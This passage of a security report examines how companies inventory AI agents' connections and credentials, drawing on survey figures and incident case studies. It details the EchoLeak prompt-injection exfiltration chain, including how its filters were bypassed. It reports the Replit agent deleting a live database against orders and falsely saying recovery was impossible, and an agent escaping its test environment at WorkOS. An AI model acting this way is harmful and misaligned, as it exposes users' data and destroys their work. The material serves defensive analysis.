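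*Exposed by Design* reports a higher figure: 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Many of these used a fixed token or a key, so the share open to anyone was lower. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential found 106 among 464, or 23%. Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70% if it also counted every server without OAuth. Part of the gap may come from how the 414 were selected. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 640 servers but could fully test only those that responded properly. Some of the others had refused the connection, and excluding servers that refuse strangers makes the sample look less secure.

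The study also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication. Over three days, 22% of the servers it rated critical disappeared, compared with 41.6% of all servers. Only 41 servers were rated critical, so the difference is uncertain, but it does not suggest that the most dangerous servers are short-lived experiments.

Using OAuth doesn't guarantee sound authorisation either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. They tested only servers that a stranger could register with and test from start to finish, and had to exclude 316 others because of strict company access controls, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded systems. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) looked for a related authorisation flaw, which it calls caller identity confusion, and found it in 2,846 of 6,137 MCP servers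 (46.4%). The paper notes that a count of flawed servers isn't enough to assess the danger, since one server might expose only web searches and another a database.

### Figures from security firms

Scans of public servers can't show what an employee has connected inside a company. Token Security, which sells products for managing AI agents' identities and access, found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had live credentials. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, discusses the finding in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. He thinks that companies treat agents as disposable experiments and that business users often create them outside the normal process for reviewing access.

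The interview gives no sample size and doesn't identify whose chatbots the firm examined. They presumably belonged to its customers, and companies that buy such a product may have more agents, or more trouble with them, than others. The figure also counts a day-old chatbot the same as one forgotten for a year. It leaves out chatbots that people used once and abandoned, which may be just as neglected.

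Prompt injection can't reach an unused chatbot until somebody runs it, because it reads no mail before then. But someone could steal its credentials or start using it without knowing what it can access. Revoking those credentials should disrupt the company very little, so unused agents are a good place to start a clean-up, even if the true share is far below 65.4%.

Token Security also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials, meaning a fixed key in the agent's settings, instead of OAuth, which would have been safer. Apelblat says this is because a fixed key is the quickest way to get a demonstration working and most business users don't understand OAuth. If the figure is close to typical, a company that relied only on its login service's list of OAuth grants would miss the credentials behind about half of its chatbots' external actions.

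The 65.4% is a share of chatbots and the 51% is a share of actions, and a few chatbots with many actions could account for most of the hard-coded keys. Multiplying the two percentages therefore doesn't show that a third of chatbots are unused and have hard-coded keys.

Among agents that companies run in the cloud, 81% used frameworks that the companies managed themselves. A cloud provider's list of the agents on its own managed service would omit these agents, so a company would have to look for them in its code and running programs.

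According to a contributed article in The Hacker News, 80% of security leaders in Material Security's survey consider unmanaged OAuth grants a significant or critical risk. Yet 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor the grants at scale, and 33% do it by hand, for example with spreadsheets. If both percentages are shares of all the organisations surveyed, as the wording suggests, at most 22% monitor the grants automatically.

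The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how the firm chose them, and it promotes Material Security's own product for monitoring OAuth grants. The 80% figure measures concern, which might come from an incident or from reading about the risk. The 45% figure is more useful because it describes what organisations do, although a company with 15 grants may not need to monitor them "at scale". The questions also covered every kind of connected application, so the survey can't show how well companies track AI agents specifically.

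*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), surveyed people directly about AI, but only 18 of them, from 13 organisations. Fourteen (78%) reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The study doesn't involve the two security firms' product or sales motive. Even with a random sample of that size, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The respondents were also taking part in a workshop on AI supply chains, so they may have been unusually aware of what they couldn't see.

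### The EU register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms in the European Union to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology providers. Each firm submits its register to its national regulator, which passes it on to the European supervisors. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* explains that the supervisors also use the registers to decide which providers are critical to the EU's financial system.

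The European Commission's templates for the register include a table for supply chains. A firm gives its direct provider rank 1, that provider's subcontractor rank 2, and so on, and records who supplies whom, so the table is a simple dependency graph. If many banks use different software companies that all rent servers from the same cloud provider, the combined registers can show that shared dependency. Firms only have to list subcontractors that underpin services for their critical or important functions, so a subcontractor behind a minor tool may not appear.

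In 2024 the supervisors held a voluntary trial. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* reports that 1,039 firms took part and that 947 registers passed the technical checks needed for analysis. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2024), 6.5% of the analysed registers (about 62) passed all 116 data quality checks, and half of the others failed fewer than five.

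The 6.5% pass rate is less bad than it sounds, because a single error was enough for a register to fail. If a register had a 97.7% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass all 116 about 7% of the time. The actual errors were less evenly spread, however. On those assumptions, about 13% of the registers would have failed five or more checks, but about 47% did.

Linklaters reports that missing information accounted for 86% of the errors, which the supervisors had expected because they had asked firms only for their "best efforts". EY, a consultancy, says most submissions weren't complete registers. Even so, they listed more than 25,000 contracts and about 10,000 providers.

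Official reporting began in 2025, and the supervisors planned to apply the rules more strictly than in the trial, so the trial's pass rate probably understates the quality of later registers. But the firms that volunteered may have been better prepared than the rest, which would have made the trial's results look too good.

Even with a high pass rate, registers could be incomplete, because a check can detect a missing end date but can't easily detect a contract that the firm forgot to enter. The register also records much less about each connection than an AI inventory needs. A bank that used the scheduling vendor would list the contract, but the register has no field for the calendar scopes of the vendor's token. It would also omit the link between the bank's own two agents, because no outside provider is involved.

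### What each source would find in the support system

The biases are easier to see if we ask what each kind of evidence would reveal about the company with the support assistant and the billing agent.

| Source | Tends to overcount | Tends to undercount | What it would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scans | Test and demonstration servers | Servers inside company networks or on users' own machines | Nothing, unless the company put an MCP server online |
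| Skill registry scans | Skills that few people use; capabilities that a skill never exercises | Private skills; code that a skill downloads later | Nothing, unless an agent used a public skill |
| Download counts | Repeated installations by the same user | Remote servers; internal copies | At most, a few extra downloads |
| Security firms' customer data | Problems that lead companies to buy the product | Other companies; systems that the product can't read | The vendor's token and the assistant's permanent key, if the company were a customer |
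| Opinion surveys | Concern about well-publicised risks | Connections that respondents don't know about | A manager's opinion of how well the company tracks its connections |
| Compulsory returns | Serious failures, if one blank field counts as a failed register | Forgotten contracts; free tools; internal links | The contract with the scheduling vendor, if the company were a financial firm |

All six would probably miss the ticket link, through which a stranger could obtain a refund, because finding it requires access to the company's own systems. Researchers could ask a random sample of companies for that access, build an inventory of each from several sources, and compare it with the company's existing records. This would measure the share of connections that companies have recorded, which survey respondents can only guess.

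## Incident and vulnerability reports

Incident reports can reveal connections inside companies that scans and surveys miss, because investigators read a company's own logs after something goes wrong. The same four questions apply to five cases from 2025 and 2026: which connection the harm came through, what authority came with it, whether an inventory would have shown it beforehand, and which control would have cut or narrowed the connection. In three cases, attackers stole credentials. The other two are EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found before any known attack, and an incident at Replit in which an AI agent deleted a database with no attacker involved.

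### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to those records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google investigators' finding that, from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, someone used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.

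The usual victim count for the Salesloft Drift breach, 700, comes from The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The article quotes Google's investigators as saying they knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the figure isn't a count of confirmed thefts. A later contributed article in The Hacker News left out the word "potentially".

A stolen token let the thief do whatever Drift could do. The thief counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's records, then downloaded some of them, requesting up to 10,000 support cases in one query. Larsen and colleagues don't list the tokens' scopes, but a chat agent for sales enquiries hardly needs that many old support cases. They think the thief mainly wanted more credentials, because he or she searched the exported data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for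 Snowflake, a data storage service.

Attackers can find credentials in support cases because customers paste them in when they ask for help. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, was one of the victims and urged its customers to replace any credentials they had shared in a support case. A Workday customer could therefore have a password stolen through Drift without ever having used Drift. A path search would miss this route because the password sits in a text field and no permission connects the customer's systems to Drift.

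An inventory would have shown the main connection, since a company can look up which applications have access to its Salesforce account. But Drift was an approved product, and its entry would have looked the same on 7 August as a year earlier. The entry would have been more useful after the theft became public. Salesloft first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company with a good inventory could have listed those tokens immediately. Workday also had to find out which of its suppliers used Drift, which is harder to look up.

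Okta, which sells login and identity services, also used Drift but didn't lose any data. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), somebody tried to use stolen tokens against its systems and its defences blocked the attempts. Okta has a commercial interest in this account, but its case is the best available comparison with the Drift customers that lost data. One defence against a stolen token is to accept it only from the supplier's own network addresses. This rule would have blocked 18 of the 20 attacker addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, because they belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss from any token the thief did use.

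Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August 2025, but similar thefts followed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes the theft of Salesforce tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, beginning in late October 2025. The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* (2026) covers a third case, at Klue, which analyses its customers' competitors.

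### Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Vercel (2026) traces its breach, which it disclosed in April 2026, to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker moved through four connections:

1. A stolen Context.ai token gave access to the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel.
2. The Google account gave access to the employee's Vercel account.
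3. The Vercel account led into one of the company's internal environments.
4. From there, the attacker could decrypt some customers' environment variables, which are settings where applications often keep keys and passwords.

Context.ai's product let AI agents act in a user's other applications, such as email and documents. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), a Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings appear to have permitted. Those permissions covered only the Google account, but that account gave access to other systems, so the resulting token could be used to reach customers' secrets.

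The connection would have appeared in Vercel's list of OAuth grants but not in its contracts or invoices, because Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Vercel has since published the application's identifier so that other companies can search their own grant lists for it, and any of them could have run the same search before the breach. To show the danger, an inventory would also have had to record that someone with the employee's Google account could get into the employee's Vercel account, and what that account could reach.

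If new applications had needed an administrator's approval, the administrator could have refused the grant. A better control would have been to make customers' secrets unreadable once stored, which would also help against an attacker who got in another way. Vercel already offered this for variables that customers marked as "sensitive". The attacker decrypted variables without that mark, and Vercel told customers to replace any keys, tokens and database passwords among them. "Non-sensitive" described only how Vercel stored a value, so a value with that label could still do damage if exposed. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

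The breach also shows how long a stolen token can go unnoticed. Context.ai detected and stopped an intrusion in March 2026 and hired a forensic firm. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. Until then, it had no reason to warn users that they should revoke their grants.

### Composio

Composio provides ready-made connections between AI agents and applications such as GitHub and Gmail. Software companies build agents on it, and it stores the tokens of those companies' users. Composio (2026) disclosed on 21 May 2026 that an attacker had gained access to its internal systems. The attacker had taken credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections and 41 connections to other applications, some of them Composio's own test accounts.

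Composio puts these at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held roughly 1.7 million connections in total. Few other components in a customer's system would have effects that widespread if compromised.

The attacker got in through an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failures, and used it to reach automated systems that repaired faulty connectors. The attacker then registered malicious tools and eventually ran code in the environment where customers' tools run. As in the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the attacker gained much greater privileges through a tool that sounded harmless.

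Composio's own inventory could have shown this path if it recorded the link between monitoring and repair as well as the permissions of each. It should also have marked the repair systems as able to register tools, if the attacker used that ability. Another route would have been easier to miss. The attacker stole Gmail tokens from some Composio employees and used them to get into other systems that email login links. Anyone who can read the mailbox can use those links, but an inventory might record only that the token can "read email".

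Composio's customers could have listed it as a supplier, but they couldn't see its internal tools. The people whose tokens it held might not have known about it. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says the company used Composio to connect its product to outside data. The breach affected some of its customers' GitHub tokens but not Hyperagent's own systems. Those customers would have needed an inventory that included their supplier's supplier to know that they depended on Composio.

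The most direct control would have been to cut the monitoring tool's access to the repair systems or to have a person approve each repair. Composio could still have received reports of failures, but repairs would have taken longer. Tools already ran in an isolated environment, but this didn't help enough because the attacker could add tools inside it.

Cleaning up was also difficult. Composio revoked the tokens it could across about 100 types of connection and asked more than 50 outside providers to revoke others. It warned customers that deleting a connection from Composio doesn't necessarily cancel the token with the provider. Composio deleted all older keys to its own service about 18 hours after it first warned that some might have leaked, so customers who hadn't replaced theirs by then lost service. Mintlify, another customer, disabled the affected features and stopped using Composio.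 An inventory should therefore record how to revoke each credential and what would stop working if it were revoked. The two example records for the support system leave out this information.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's emails, files and chats. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 in the official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711.

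The researchers showed that an email could make Copilot leak data without the recipient opening it or clicking anything:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains hidden instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts internal data into the web address of an image in its answer.
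4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address and the data in it to the outsider.

Extraction requires two paths, and both were present here. One ran from the outside sender through the mailbox to Copilot, and the other ran from the internal files through Copilot's answer back to the sender. Copilot could retrieve anything the employee was allowed to read, while the sender only had to be able to send email.

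A customer's inventory could have recorded that Copilot read both outside mail and internal files. It would probably have missed the route by which data could leave, because few people would list an answer on an employee's screen as a connection to the internet. Microsoft had defences, including a filter for injected instructions and a rule that allowed images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past the filter by changing the wording, and past the address rule by using an approved Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other addresses. No customer could have learned from an inventory that these defences would fail. But the way around the address rule shows why a list of approved destinations should also record where each one can send data.

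Keeping outside email away from Copilot when it answers questions about internal files would have blocked the attack path, but employees often need answers that draw on both. Blocking images that load automatically would have closed this particular route for data to leave, with little inconvenience to users. Either way, customers relied on Microsoft for the repair. From their own inventories, they could at most have learned which employees and files were exposed in the meantime.

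### The Replit database deletion

Replit offers a service in which an AI agent writes and runs applications. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with it when the agent deleted his live database. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had told the agent several times not to make any changes.

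A search that starts from outside senders would have missed this risk because no outsider was involved. Replit's agent caused the harm through its direct connection to the database, where it had permission to delete live data. An analyst also has to search from each agent for what it could damage by mistake. Here, that search would have needed to follow only the connection from the agent to the database.

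An inventory would have been more likely to help in this case than in the others. It would have shown that the agent could change the production database, and that the only approval rule was an instruction in a conversation. That instruction had no effect on the agent's permissions. However, Lemkin might not have been able to find this out himself, because Replit had designed the connection and he was paying the company to handle such details.

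Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which prevents the agent from deleting live records while it works on the code. It also started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Read-only access to production data would have protected the live records in much the same way as separating the databases.

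Backups limited the damage. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. A company should therefore keep its own record of where its backups are and how to restore them, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's answers. The agent also shouldn't be able to delete the backups.

### Stolen AI keys in late 2026

Of the three incidents that Arghire (2026) grouped together on 4 November 2026 in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, only Northflank's clearly fits the pattern of stolen credentials. Northflank, a hosting platform, told customers on 30 October to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables, and some customers reported that somebody had used their AI keys. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), the company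 had not said how the attackers got in. Trigger.dev's incident, reported on 1 November, can't be classified yet because the company had shared no details of the attack by the next day (Read and McCarthy, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, 2026). The WorkOS incident did not involve token theft. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher's AI agent left its test environment and copied sales and support data from an internal tool that should not have been reachable from the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in test environments had reached real outside systems.

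The October breach at Railway, another hosting platform, is better documented. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* summarises the company's own report. The attacker exploited a flaw in the system that builds customers' applications and took a credential meant only for tasks such as uploading finished builds. But another internal system accepted it as proof of a trusted client, which gave the attacker a copy of Railway's source code. The attacker used the code to find a misconfigured identity and, through it, a machine that could decrypt customers' variables. The breach exposed up to about 100,000 customer workspaces.

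If Railway's inventory had recorded only the credential's intended purpose, it would have listed the credential as low-risk. The inventory would have needed to record every system that accepted the credential. Testing is the surest way to find those systems, because the people who issued the credential presumably didn't know about the other system.

Attackers want these keys because they can run AI models at someone else's expense. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, followed two stolen keys from one of the breached platforms. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the timing:

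| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised use | 30 minutes after the theft | 30 minutes after the theft |
| Start of heavy use | Fourth day | Seventh day |
| Volume | About 800,000 calls in 30 hours | About 1.7 million calls in 13 hours |
| Successful calls | About 90% | More than 1 million |

Attackers used the two keys to run up more than $100,000 in charges at list prices. A company that knew where it had stored each key, and replaced the affected ones within three days, would have prevented nearly all of this use. Two keys are too few to show how long attackers usually wait, but the delays before attackers used them are some of the best available evidence that an inventory can limit losses after a breach.

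A company can also avoid storing such keys. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026), the monitoring company Datadog recommends that applications use their own short-lived identities to access AI models where the service supports this. A thief who copied the stored variables would then get no permanent AI key.

### Connections that never make a report

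People write incident reports when something goes wrong, so the reports can't show how often similar connections cause no harm. Suppose 20 companies in a year report breaches that each began with one employee's broad OAuth grant. If all companies together had 50,000 such grants, the risk that year was 0.04% per grant, but if they had 500, it was 4%. The 20 reports would look the same in both cases, though a company would have good reason to act much faster in the second.

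A breach at a supplier may leave most of its connections unharmed. Composio's list of stolen credentials leaves out 99.7% of its active connections, but the company was still investigating and couldn't rule out further leaks. Of the listed credentials, 99% were for GitHub. GitHub tokens may have been easier to steal, or the attacker may have preferred them, so this figure doesn't show that GitHub connections are generally more dangerous than Gmail ones.

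Reports also miss breaches that nobody notices. The agent at WorkOS first got into the internal tool on 25 October. The company noticed only on 30 October, after the agent had copied records in bulk and an employee saw unusually high use of a connected system. If the agent had copied a few records a day, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The number of harmful connections could therefore be higher than the reports suggest, though the share of all connections that cause harm could still be very low.

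### Who explains the cause

Most of what is known about these cases comes from companies that needed to reassure their customers. Vercel begins its account with the compromise of Context.ai. Context.ai points out that a Vercel employee granted the permissions and that Vercel's settings allowed it. The two accounts are compatible, but each emphasizes the other company's role. Vercel and Composio both describe their attackers as highly skilled, which makes a breach sound less avoidable. The description may be accurate, but neither bulletin contains enough detail for an outsider to check it.

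Reported causes and dates can change as investigators learn more. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported an AI-assisted attack tool and linked the incident to a rise in such attacks. Four days later the company said there had been no malicious intent. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start of the Vercel intrusion to about February 2026, when malware infected a system at Context.ai. An earlier version of its analysis gave June 2024. Anyone who used that date to estimate how long the attackers stayed hidden would have overestimated by about 20 months.

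Security firms have a commercial reason to favor causes that their products address. In Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a contributor from Material Security calls the Vercel and Composio breaches "the same attack, run twice", both beginning with a stolen OAuth token. Material Security sells protection against such attacks. Composio's own account instead starts with the internal monitoring tool and presents the stolen Gmail tokens as a route into other systems. Better monitoring of OAuth grants might have caught the attack on Vercel early, but it would have left Composio's monitoring tool connected to its repair systems. The contributed article in The Hacker News similarly gives phishing as the likely source of the Drift tokens. But according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert, Salesloft confirmed that the attackers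 had been in its software development platform between March and June 2025.

The Replit agent's own explanation of why it deleted the data, which Lemkin published, is even less reliable evidence. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a language model generates such an explanation when asked, in the same way as any other text. A log of the commands the agent ran is much better evidence of what happened, though it may not show why.

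### The problem of hindsight

When people say after a breach that an inventory would have shown the connection, they usually mean only that it would have been listed. To prevent the breach, a reviewer would also have had to notice the connection among many others and persuade someone to change it.

| Case | Where the connection could have appeared | Why a reviewer might have passed over it |
|---|---|---|
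| Drift | Salesforce's list of connected applications | An approved product was using its normal access |
| Vercel | Google Workspace's list of OAuth grants | It looked like one employee trying out an office tool |
| Composio | Settings of the monitoring and repair systems | The tool's job was to report failures |
| EchoLeak | Documentation of Copilot's data sources, but probably not the way out | Microsoft had filters in place |
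| Replit | The agent's database permissions | The user had told the agent to change nothing |

Suppose Vercel had listed 400 grants before the breach and found that 60 were as broad as the one to Context.ai. At an hour each, reviewing those 60 would have taken a week and a half, and the reviewer would still have had no way of knowing which one would lead to the breach. The company might reasonably have removed all 60, which would have prevented this breach but also taken away 59 other tools that employees were using without trouble. These numbers are invented, and whether the review would have been worth the effort depends on the real ones.

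A reviewer could have recognized some of these risks without knowing about any attack. Replit's agent should not have been able to delete a live database while instructed to change nothing, and the "Allow All" grant to Context.ai violated the principle of least privilege from the day the employee approved it. By contrast, Drift's connection to Salesforce would have looked like those of other approved applications, unless its scopes were wider than it needed.

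Researchers could test whether inventories help people foresee breaches. They could take inventories that companies made before a breach, mix them with inventories from similar companies that had no breach, and remove the names. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would then mark the ten connections in each inventory that they would change first. If they marked the harmful connection for 12 of 20 breached companies, the inventories would have given useful warning in 60% of cases. The researchers would also have to check how often reviewers marked as many connections as "urgent" at companies that had no breach.
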